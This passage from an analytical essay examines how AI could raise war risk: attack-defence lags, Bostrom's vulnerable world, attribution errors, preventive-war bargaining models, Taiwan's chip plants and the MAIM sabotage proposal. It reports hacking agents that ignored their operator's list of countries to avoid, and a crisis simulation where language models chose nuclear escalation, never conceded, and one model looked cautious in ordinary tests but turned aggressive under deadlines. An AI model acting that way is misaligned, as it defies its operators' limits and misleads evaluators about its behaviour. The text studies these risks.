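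Biology gives defenders some advantages. Someone still has to make the pathogen, so a capable model doesn't give every user a biological weapon. Some defences, such as good masks and better outbreak monitoring, work against many diseases and can be ready before anyone knows which disease is coming. A government considering an epidemic as a weapon would also have to fear for its own people, though that risk might not deter a doomsday cult.

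### Using the lag to prepare

The lag between the frontier and its followers gives defenders time to prepare, which the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), she argues that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability rare for long, because the cost of reaching it falls so quickly. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

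The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nuclear-style inspections are no longer enough against terrorists who can run a model on their own hardware.

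Toner distinguishes the spread of dangerous capabilities from the race to build the most advanced AI. Export controls on chips won't stop someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement, but they can limit how many countries build data centres with hundreds of thousands of them. Chip controls may therefore do more to preserve a country's lead than to keep older, dangerous capabilities away from small groups.

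During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests governments could plan for recovery from large cyberattacks and help power and water companies improve their security. For biology, her suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. She offers these only as examples because she isn't an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly calls for adaptation alongside limits on what models can do, and uses "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt.

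Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Defenders can make better use of that time if they get early access to new models. For example, the organisations that got Claude Mythos Preview early had a head start of about seven months in securing their software.

Seven months is enough to fix many flaws in a web browser, but probably not to replace old control systems in thousands of hospitals and waterworks. The buffer in biology may be much too short. In early 2025, Toner thought this buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its own models were close to that ability. If biological skills spread about as fast as others, open-weight models reached that level within a year, and few countries had built much new protection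 by then.

Toner herself names other limits. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Very fast progress could bring several new threats at once, along with economic and political upheaval, and she writes that she wouldn't like our chances then. A buffer also requires defenders to know about the capability. If a laboratory keeps its best model secret, a spy may steal it before most defenders know it exists.

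### A vulnerable world

Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is about technologies for which no adequate defence arrives in time. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Many such disasters would fall far short of extinction.

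Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep the idea secret, but other physicists would have found it, and if a government had closed every physics department, people would have wondered why. In the optimistic version of Bostrom's story, cities burn until governments confiscate glass and batteries and raid private homes.

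The danger depends on how destructive an attack would be as well as how easy it is to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, since only one team would have to succeed.

The world can be vulnerable even if only a few states have a dangerous technology. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever superpower struck first would have expected to survive, and fear of the other side's strike could have pushed either into war.

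Persuading potential attackers to change their minds would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate is low because we don't know whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone. Those death tolls span a factor of about 10,000, and halving the number of attackers would change the outcome only in a narrow part of that range.

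Bostrom concludes that protecting the world against black balls in general would require states that can stop almost anyone from preparing an attack, and some form of global governance that can stop states themselves. For the first requirement, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The second requirement could be met by agreement, but Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower would also meet it, so the fear of many states and groups holding dangerous capabilities can become an argument for one dominant power.

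Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots stay in power, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The urn analogy doesn't show how soon a black ball might come, and new defences can make some black balls less dangerous. For the risk of war, his most worrying example is the easily made pathogen, because an attacker wouldn't need to be a great power to use it.

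### The case for wide access

Many people fear concentration of power more than its spread. When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have an AI superpower. Bostrom agrees in his 2017 paper on openness that sharing code and research makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits.

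But sharing also brings competitors closer together, which makes it harder for any of them to slow down. Suppose developing a safe way to control a new AI system takes six months after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but a developer in a close race would lose the lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more teams there are near the frontier, the more likely at least one will go ahead without the safeguards.

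Supporters of openness can reply that several AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, because developers who share code may build the same flaw into all their systems. He adds that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them.

The effects of openness also depend on what is shared. Bostrom favours sharing safety techniques, which helps everyone. He also sees advantages in letting outsiders examine AI systems, since developers may deceive themselves about how safe their own systems are. Openness about goals could build trust. If every competitor expected a share of the benefits even after losing the race, each would have less reason to cut corners.

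The argument that wide access helps defence is strongest in software. Organisations that need protection far outnumber serious attackers, and many of these organisations can't afford the best closed models or aren't allowed to use them. An open-weight model lets a school or a small country's government search its own systems for flaws without sending its data abroad. In biology, wide access helps defence less, because a country with a good model still has to manufacture vaccines.

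Wide access also matters to middle powers, countries that have some AI industry but can't match the United States or China. In a 2026 paper, the London think tank Chatham House argues that the AI market could become multipolar. Military spending is helping AI companies grow in countries such as Israel, South Korea and Ukraine, and governments that distrust foreign suppliers want their own systems. If investors lose patience with the enormous cost of frontier models, cheaper open ones could become more attractive. Chatham House describes three races: to build the best AI, to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. It thinks smaller countries have better chances in the last two.

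Chatham House calls its scenarios speculative, and the United States and China still lead in nearly everything needed for frontier AI. But a model that is only good enough for business may also be good enough for hacking. If twenty middle powers build their own AI industries, a superpower can't cut them off as easily, but twenty more governments could make a dangerous mistake. Most of those governments would be much easier to deter than a terrorist group.

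### How a small attack could start a large war

A small group could start a war it couldn't fight itself if the state it attacks blames another state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attack to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Attackers can also plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left traces that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian intelligence officers over the attack.

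As more states and groups become able to carry out an attack, evidence about who did it becomes less reliable. Suppose the evidence points to a rival state in 90 per cent of the attacks that the rival carries out and in 10 per cent of those by anyone else. If the rival is behind half of all attacks, evidence against it is right 90 per cent of the time. If many other groups gain the same ability and the rival is behind only one attack in twenty, the same evidence is right 32 per cent of the time. If a government kept trusting the evidence as much as before, about two-thirds of its accusations against the rival would be wrong.

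The victim may also identify the attackers correctly and still blame a state for supporting them. The men who killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914 had received weapons from Serbian officers. Austria-Hungary held Serbia's government responsible, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. In December 2001, gunmen attacked India's parliament, and India blamed groups based in Pakistan. The two nuclear powers moved hundreds of thousands of troops towards their border but didn't go to war.

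AI could create suspicion between states in new ways. If a criminal group used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down part of the American power grid, some officials might suspect China, although anyone can download the model. Attackers also may not control whom their AI agents hit. In the August 2026 campaign that Ezra and Zhang describe, the operator gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, and the agents ignored it. Agents like these could break into a nuclear-armed state's military network even if their operator only wanted to rob schools.

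Most cyberattacks have not led to anything close to war. In 2017, the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. Western governments had months to investigate before they responded with sanctions and criminal charges. An attack that disabled a country's missile-warning system during a crisis might leave its leaders only minutes to decide whether a nuclear strike was coming.

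An epidemic would leave governments more time to respond, but perhaps less certainty about its origin. They still disagree about how Covid-19 began. If a new disease spread during a confrontation over Taiwan, each side might suspect the other of releasing it, even if a small group or an accident was responsible.

In the Brookings essay collection *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security discuss whether their countries could work together against misuse of AI by non-state groups. The two governments could, for example, set up a direct channel for asking each other about an attack before retaliating, though the government that asked would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

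## Why might a shift in AI power start a war?

A state that expected to fall far behind in AI might choose to fight while it still had a good chance of winning. Its rival could make promises to avoid war, but nobody could force the rival to keep them once it was stronger. A large, fast shift is much more dangerous than a slow one. Nuclear weapons make such a war far less attractive, but governments could still start one by accident if they misjudged each other or left too much to machines.

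### Why states fight when both would lose

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states in a dispute should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they both want a territory worth $100 billion, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them $20 billion. Fighting is then worth $30 billion to each side on average, which is less than the $50 billion each would get from an equal split.

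The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that wars occur because no world government exists to prevent them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, replied that this doesn't explain why two states fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. Each may misjudge the other's strength and determination, because both have reason to hide or exaggerate their own. Or they may see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

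Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over them are commitment problems too. Two states could both do better by drawing lots for the throne than by fighting over it, but the loser might go to war anyway.

Fearon leaves out leaders who act irrationally and leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Such leaders surely cause some wars, but removing them all would not bring peace if sensible governments also have reasons to fight.

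### When decline makes war worthwhile

A preventive war comes from a commitment problem. In a simple model, two states share a prize, such as influence over a region, and controlling all of it is worth 1 a year. Both states care a little less about next year than about this one, so they multiply next year's benefit by d, the following year's by d², and so on. Having the whole prize forever is therefore worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d), which is 10 if d is 0.9.

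One state is in decline. It would win a war today with probability p, but a war next year or later with probability only p′. If it fights now, it can expect p/(1 − d) − c, where c is its cost of war, measured in years of holding the prize.

If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the rival can expect (1 − p′)/(1 − d) − k from fighting, where k is the rival's own cost of war. It will never settle for less than that, whatever it promised earlier. This leaves the declining state at most p′/(1 − d) + k, which it multiplies by d because the benefits start a year later. It therefore prefers war if:

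p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[p′/(1 − d) + k]

This is Powell's general condition for war, with costs defined as Fearon defines them. In the table, d is 0.9, the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, and the rival's cost of war is 1.

| Chance of winning next year | Declining state's cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 6 | 7.3 | Peace is possible |
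| 20% | 1 | 6 | 3.7 | War |
| 60% | 10 | −3 | 7.3 | Peace is possible |
| 20% | 10 | −3 | 3.7 | Peace is possible |

With the lower cost of war, the declining state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 46 per cent. With the higher cost, it accepts any decline instead of fighting.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the fall from 70 to 20 per cent took ten years, at five points a year, the rising state could leave its rival the whole prize for that time. Those ten years alone would be worth about 6.5 to the rival, more than the 6 from fighting. The rising state could still gain from this bargain because it would have most of the prize for ever afterwards. If the fall took five years, the best offer the declining state could count on would be worth about 5.9, slightly too little to prevent war. AI research at ten times the ordinary pace could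 compress a decade of change into one year, leaving too little time for such a bargain to work.

Powell gives a simpler rule for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war permanently destroys a fraction f of the prize, a sudden shift in the chance of victory leads to war only if the shift is larger than f/(1 − f). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than half the prize, so the rule looks like a strong guarantee of peace.

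The losses from war deter a declining state less than they seem to, because their weight depends on how much the prize is worth. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10 years of influence over a region by fighting. If the declining state expects a dominant power to take its independence as well, the prize may be five times as valuable, and the same losses then equal only 2 years of holding it. With losses of 2 on each side and a fall to 20 per cent, fighting is worth 5 to the state and waiting 4.6, so it would fight. A government's beliefs about what the winner of an AI race would do could therefore matter more than the size of the lead.

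A state can also gain by striking first even if it faces no long-term decline. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would rather leave each other alone than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If a state wins 70 per cent of the time when it attacks first and 40 per cent when its rival does, peace is stable only if the two sides' combined costs of war exceed 30 per cent of the prize. Hacking may create this kind of advantage, since an attack through a hidden flaw works best before the victim has attacked or repaired anything. Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first often causes wars by itself, because even in July 1914 leaders didn't reason this way. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals that would keep the peace.

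The theory also fails to explain some wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will avoid war, since they gain by waiting. They count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that fought anyway.

### Would AI lead to a preventive war?

Fear of decline has often led great powers to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Germany in 1914 is a central case in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), by the political scientist Dale Copeland. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight before then.

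Nuclear weapons made such wars more dangerous but didn't remove the motive. Rendall and colleagues, citing Copeland, say that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union was secretly setting up missiles in Cuba that would soon be ready to fire. President Kennedy blockaded the island and prepared for an invasion, although he reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could confirm the removal by photographing the missiles as they left, but a promise not to train a more powerful AI would be much harder to check.

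Rendall and colleagues still see reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Leaders have never seen superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's AI programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they add that either might take the risk to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the other's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems.

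Events have weakened the argument that leaders will ignore superintelligence. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in September that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should share the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI. The two governments hoped to discuss risks including AI models going rogue. Trump has also written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he believes that, he is unlikely to regard a rival's breakthrough as harmless.

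METR has also found at Anthropic the first signs that AI research is getting faster. They don't amount to an intelligence explosion, but a worried Chinese government might act before it has proof of one.

A preventive war over AI looks unlikely at present. Fear of nuclear war seems as strong a restraint as before, and the new American measures against China's AI companies in November, such as licences for rented chips, were economic. The lag between the two countries has shown no clear trend for several years, so neither has much reason yet to expect its position to collapse suddenly. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not clearly behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that the United States has let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions. The risk of war could rise within months, however, if one country's lead began to compound.

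AI might also make promises easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could help monitor arms control agreements and let states make binding commitments. For instance, an AI inspector could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether the work there broke an agreement. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and they would need it before the shift in power.

### Misjudging a rival's strength

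Two states can also fight because they disagree about who would win. In the earlier example, each side had an even chance of winning a $100 billion territory in a war that would cost it $20 billion. If each thought it had an 80 per cent chance, each would expect a net gain of $60 billion from fighting, and no division of the territory could give both sides that much.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, which Japan won. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. But it couldn't simply tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

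AI makes this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Secret cyberattacks can leave a state even less informed, since it might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its networks. The rival could not safely reveal the breach, because proving that it could switch off the state's radar, for example, would also show the state what to repair.

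Similar mistakes can happen without any plan to attack. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, warns that if American and Chinese technology split into separate systems, each side could more easily mistake a failure for a deliberate act. For example, if a software fault disabled a Chinese satellite, China might think the United States had attacked it.

### Is speed or uncertainty more dangerous?

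In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions about the speed of AI development. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period, as long as governments could follow its progress.

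Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders avoid mistakes. It could model how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or warn that a rival would see a defensive move as preparation for an attack. She expects governments and companies to build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, rather than rely on a single system under the United Nations. States could, for example, let others track their chips and electricity use to show what they were doing without opening their laboratories.

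Brundage, who studies AI policy, thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies in a close race test their models less before release, and he expects governments to behave similarly. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, strategic thinking and contact between the two militaries, whereas AI could transform the balance of power in weeks or months. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack on incomplete information.

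They disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, long enough for a dangerous period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so a rushed transition now looks more likely than a long wait.

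Kreps's case also depends on openness, which has not kept up with speed, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show. Kreps accepts that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. The collection's editors suggest that the disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely, and so far it seems to.

Better information wouldn't always prevent war either. Powell points out that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it found that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. If AI made it clear that one state would soon be able to dominate another, the weaker state might no longer have a reason to put off fighting.

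The condition for preventive war depends only on how fast the two countries advance relative to each other. If both reached AGI in the same month, their chances of winning a war might hardly change, however fast they got there. But if one arrived a year earlier, in the middle of an intelligence explosion, its rival's chances could fall very quickly. Kreps's advice is therefore safest when the race is close and visible, and Brundage's warning applies most strongly when one side is secretly pulling ahead.

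### Automated decisions in a crisis

A close race could also push armed forces to automate decisions before they understand the machines. Brundage compares the result to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. In a "flash war", one side's system would respond to a suspicious move, the other side's system would respond in turn, and the fighting could grow before anyone understood what had started it.

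In 2024 the United States and China declared that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, the statement followed careful and often halting talks, which people outside government kept going when official contact had stopped. They then held no more official talks on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, but by September, after many delays, AI had become one subject in a meeting about trade.

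The declaration also doesn't bind every nuclear state. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. A weaker state that was falling behind might want a similar system, since it would have the most reason to fear a disarming strike. The system might react less rashly than a frightened general, but it could also miss things that people understand immediately, or act on false information from an enemy.

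*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and showed the change only to that player.

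At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models reached full strategic nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a simulated accident raised to full strategic war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made an opponent back down only about a quarter of the time.

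Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. A government would also face a deadline if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI by a certain date.

The games are weaker evidence about real crises than they seem from these numbers. Payne did not vary the deadlines separately from the stories, so other features of the scenarios may have caused some of the change. In scenarios about rising and declining powers, the models always reasoned about acting before the balance shifted, but at least one of those scenarios told the player that "this opportunity may not come again". Every game had a winner and a loser, which gave the models little reason to compromise.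 No people played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models decide on nuclear war. They are more likely to advise the people who decide, and an adviser that never suggests a concession could be dangerous if a tired president had ten minutes to make a decision. The models in the experiment are also older than today's, which may behave better or worse. Armed forces should worry most about GPT-5.2, because it seemed cautious in ordinary tests but became much more aggressive when time was short.

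### Taiwan's chip plants

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. China claims Taiwan, and the United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips. American companies such as Nvidia rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, along with Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands.

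Territory that is a source of power is especially hard to bargain over, because a state that gives it up becomes weaker and can expect further demands. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon showed that this need not cause war if each concession changes the balance only slightly, because the two sides can adjust step by step. A sudden shift is more dangerous, and most of TSMC's advanced production would be lost or captured all at once.

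China might gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip plants. The plants need foreign machines, spare parts and software, and a battle could wreck them or drive away the engineers. Stopping production would be easier, and it would do the most harm to the countries that use the best chips. Export controls strengthen the incentive to do this, because the fewer of these chips China can buy, the less it loses if Taiwan stops making them. A Chinese government that feared an intelligence explosion in the United States might therefore see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow it down.

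Blockading Taiwan would be a slow and expensive way for China to hold back American AI. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, and an intelligence explosion that came mainly from better software could continue on those. A blockade would also badly damage China's own trade and could bring the nuclear war that both sides want to avoid. Taiwan's chip plants give China and the United States another reason to care about the island, but they would probably not be enough to start a war by themselves.

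### Are two powers safer than many?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether the number of great powers affects the risk of war. Waltz argued in 1964 that two are safer than several because each knows its main rival and watches it closely. Neither depends much on allies, which can drag a great power into war, as Austria-Hungary did with Germany in 1914. With several powers, each may hope that another will stop an aggressor, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s.

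Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in the same year. A world of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. States in a larger system have more partners, and opponents on one issue may be allies on another. A state with four rivals can also give each only a quarter of its attention on average, which Deutsch and Singer thought made any one quarrel less likely to grow into a war. They expected even a system of many powers to destroy itself in the long run, but thought a rigid two-power system was less stable.

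Having more pairs of powers is safer only if each pair becomes much less likely to fight. The risk adds up across pairs, as it does across holders of a dangerous capability, so ten independent pairs are as safe as one only if each is about a tenth as likely to go to war.

The historical record can't establish whether war is more likely among several great powers than between two. Europe's several great powers went to war in 1914, while the two Cold War superpowers never fought each other directly, but the superpowers also had nuclear weapons, which may explain the difference.

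AI weakens both arguments. Waltz's two powers could judge each other's strength by counting tanks and missiles, but they can't count AI the same way. Deutsch and Singer's argument relied on limited human attention, but a government with thousands of AI analysts could watch four rivals as closely as one. Bargaining theory suggests that the number of powers matters less than how fast their relative strength changes. In a race between two powers, a sudden lead threatens one rival, which has to decide alone whether to fight. In a race between five, it threatens four rivals, which would be harder to defeat together but would have to agree on which of them would attack first and risk the retaliation.

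## Would threats to sabotage AI projects keep the peace?

Threats of sabotage might slow a state's attempt to dominate through AI, but they would keep the peace much less reliably than nuclear deterrence. A government would have to judge from outside how advanced a rival's AI was and attack before it was sure, and the rival might treat the attack as the start of a war. The faster AI spreads, the less a state gains by stopping any one project.

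### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Its premise is that no great power would let a rival use AI to dominate it. Russia, for example, would hardly be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even an ally might want to stop a reckless project, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would threaten everyone. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, no state has much reason to attempt one.

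A worried state would start with the mildest measures. Its spies would find out what the rival was building and where it was vulnerable. Insiders or hackers could then secretly tamper with the training data so the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, and after that it could bomb the data centre. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

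A state could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but this would take three to five times as long as building above ground, and huge underground data centres are hard to cool. Rivals could sabotage the site during the extra years of construction, and insiders and hackers could still reach the computers once it was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary. They would use inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, to distinguish dangerous research from ordinary chatbots.

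### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return, but the two threats work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project, at least at first |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack begins | Before the rival's project succeeds |
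| What it must detect | Missile launches and explosions | Signs that AI is taking over AI research |
| Whether the victim knows who did it | Almost always | Perhaps not |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel to MAIM than nuclear retaliation is. The precedent is uncomfortable, though, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

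Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made MAD stable. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible attack, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of the situation. They doubt that it meets the other three: a state can still respond after being attacked, its response will succeed, and nobody loses control of the weapons.

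Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. A saboteur doesn't need to survive an attack first, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody ever learns who was responsible. This answers part of the objection, but a victim that can't identify the saboteur may still retaliate, possibly against the wrong country.

### Can a government see what its rival is doing?

MAIM depends on spotting a dangerous project in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and attack, and then learn that the chips were for a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing while China gained superintelligence.

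Spies can count chips and data centres, but they can't detect better algorithms that way. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed so little computing power. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, so China would have many places to watch. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who reports on a rival's progress could steal the secrets behind it.

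Arnold worries most about a sudden breakthrough. Each side might expect the other to attack as soon as it suspected one, and so decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say agreed warnings and inspections would at least reduce the dangers. They add that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it.

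Their reply shows that MAIM could be better than a race with no rules, but not that governments would know enough about their rivals' AI progress to make it safe. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much research there had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, and would have to advise on whether to attack a nuclear power.

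### Are the red lines clear enough?

One red line that Hendrycks and colleagues offer is thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this is about the last point at which a state could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a laboratory could automate a little more each month without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

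Abecassis finds a circular argument here too. The threat of sabotage is supposed to force a rival to accept inspections, but the threatening state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can see, such as ordinary data centres or factories, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. If talks fail to clarify a line, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

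Vague red lines do deter some actions, but faster research is less obvious than a blackout. AI has probably begun to speed up research at Anthropic, and no government has said how fast would be too fast. Sabotage meant as a warning may also look like an ordinary breakdown or the work of criminals.

MIRI would prefer to draw the lines earlier, around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor, but states would have to give up or delay many benefits of advanced AI.

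### How much time would sabotage buy?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can go back to the last good one. Attacks on hardware also have limits. Abecassis says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an AI company's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and its new chips keep arriving on schedule, it would replace a loss of 11 per cent in about six weeks and one of 90 per cent in about eight months, though rebuilding its data centres could take longer.

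Even a short delay could matter in a close race. An eight-month delay would erase a six-month lead, though a six-week delay would not. In the war games that Abecassis describes, however, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even bombing, stopped AI development.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could train its models across many sites or hide its data centres. For now, Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument, because frontier projects still need billions of dollars' worth of chips in huge buildings that give off a lot of heat, and a powerful state could block the supply of new chips for months or years.

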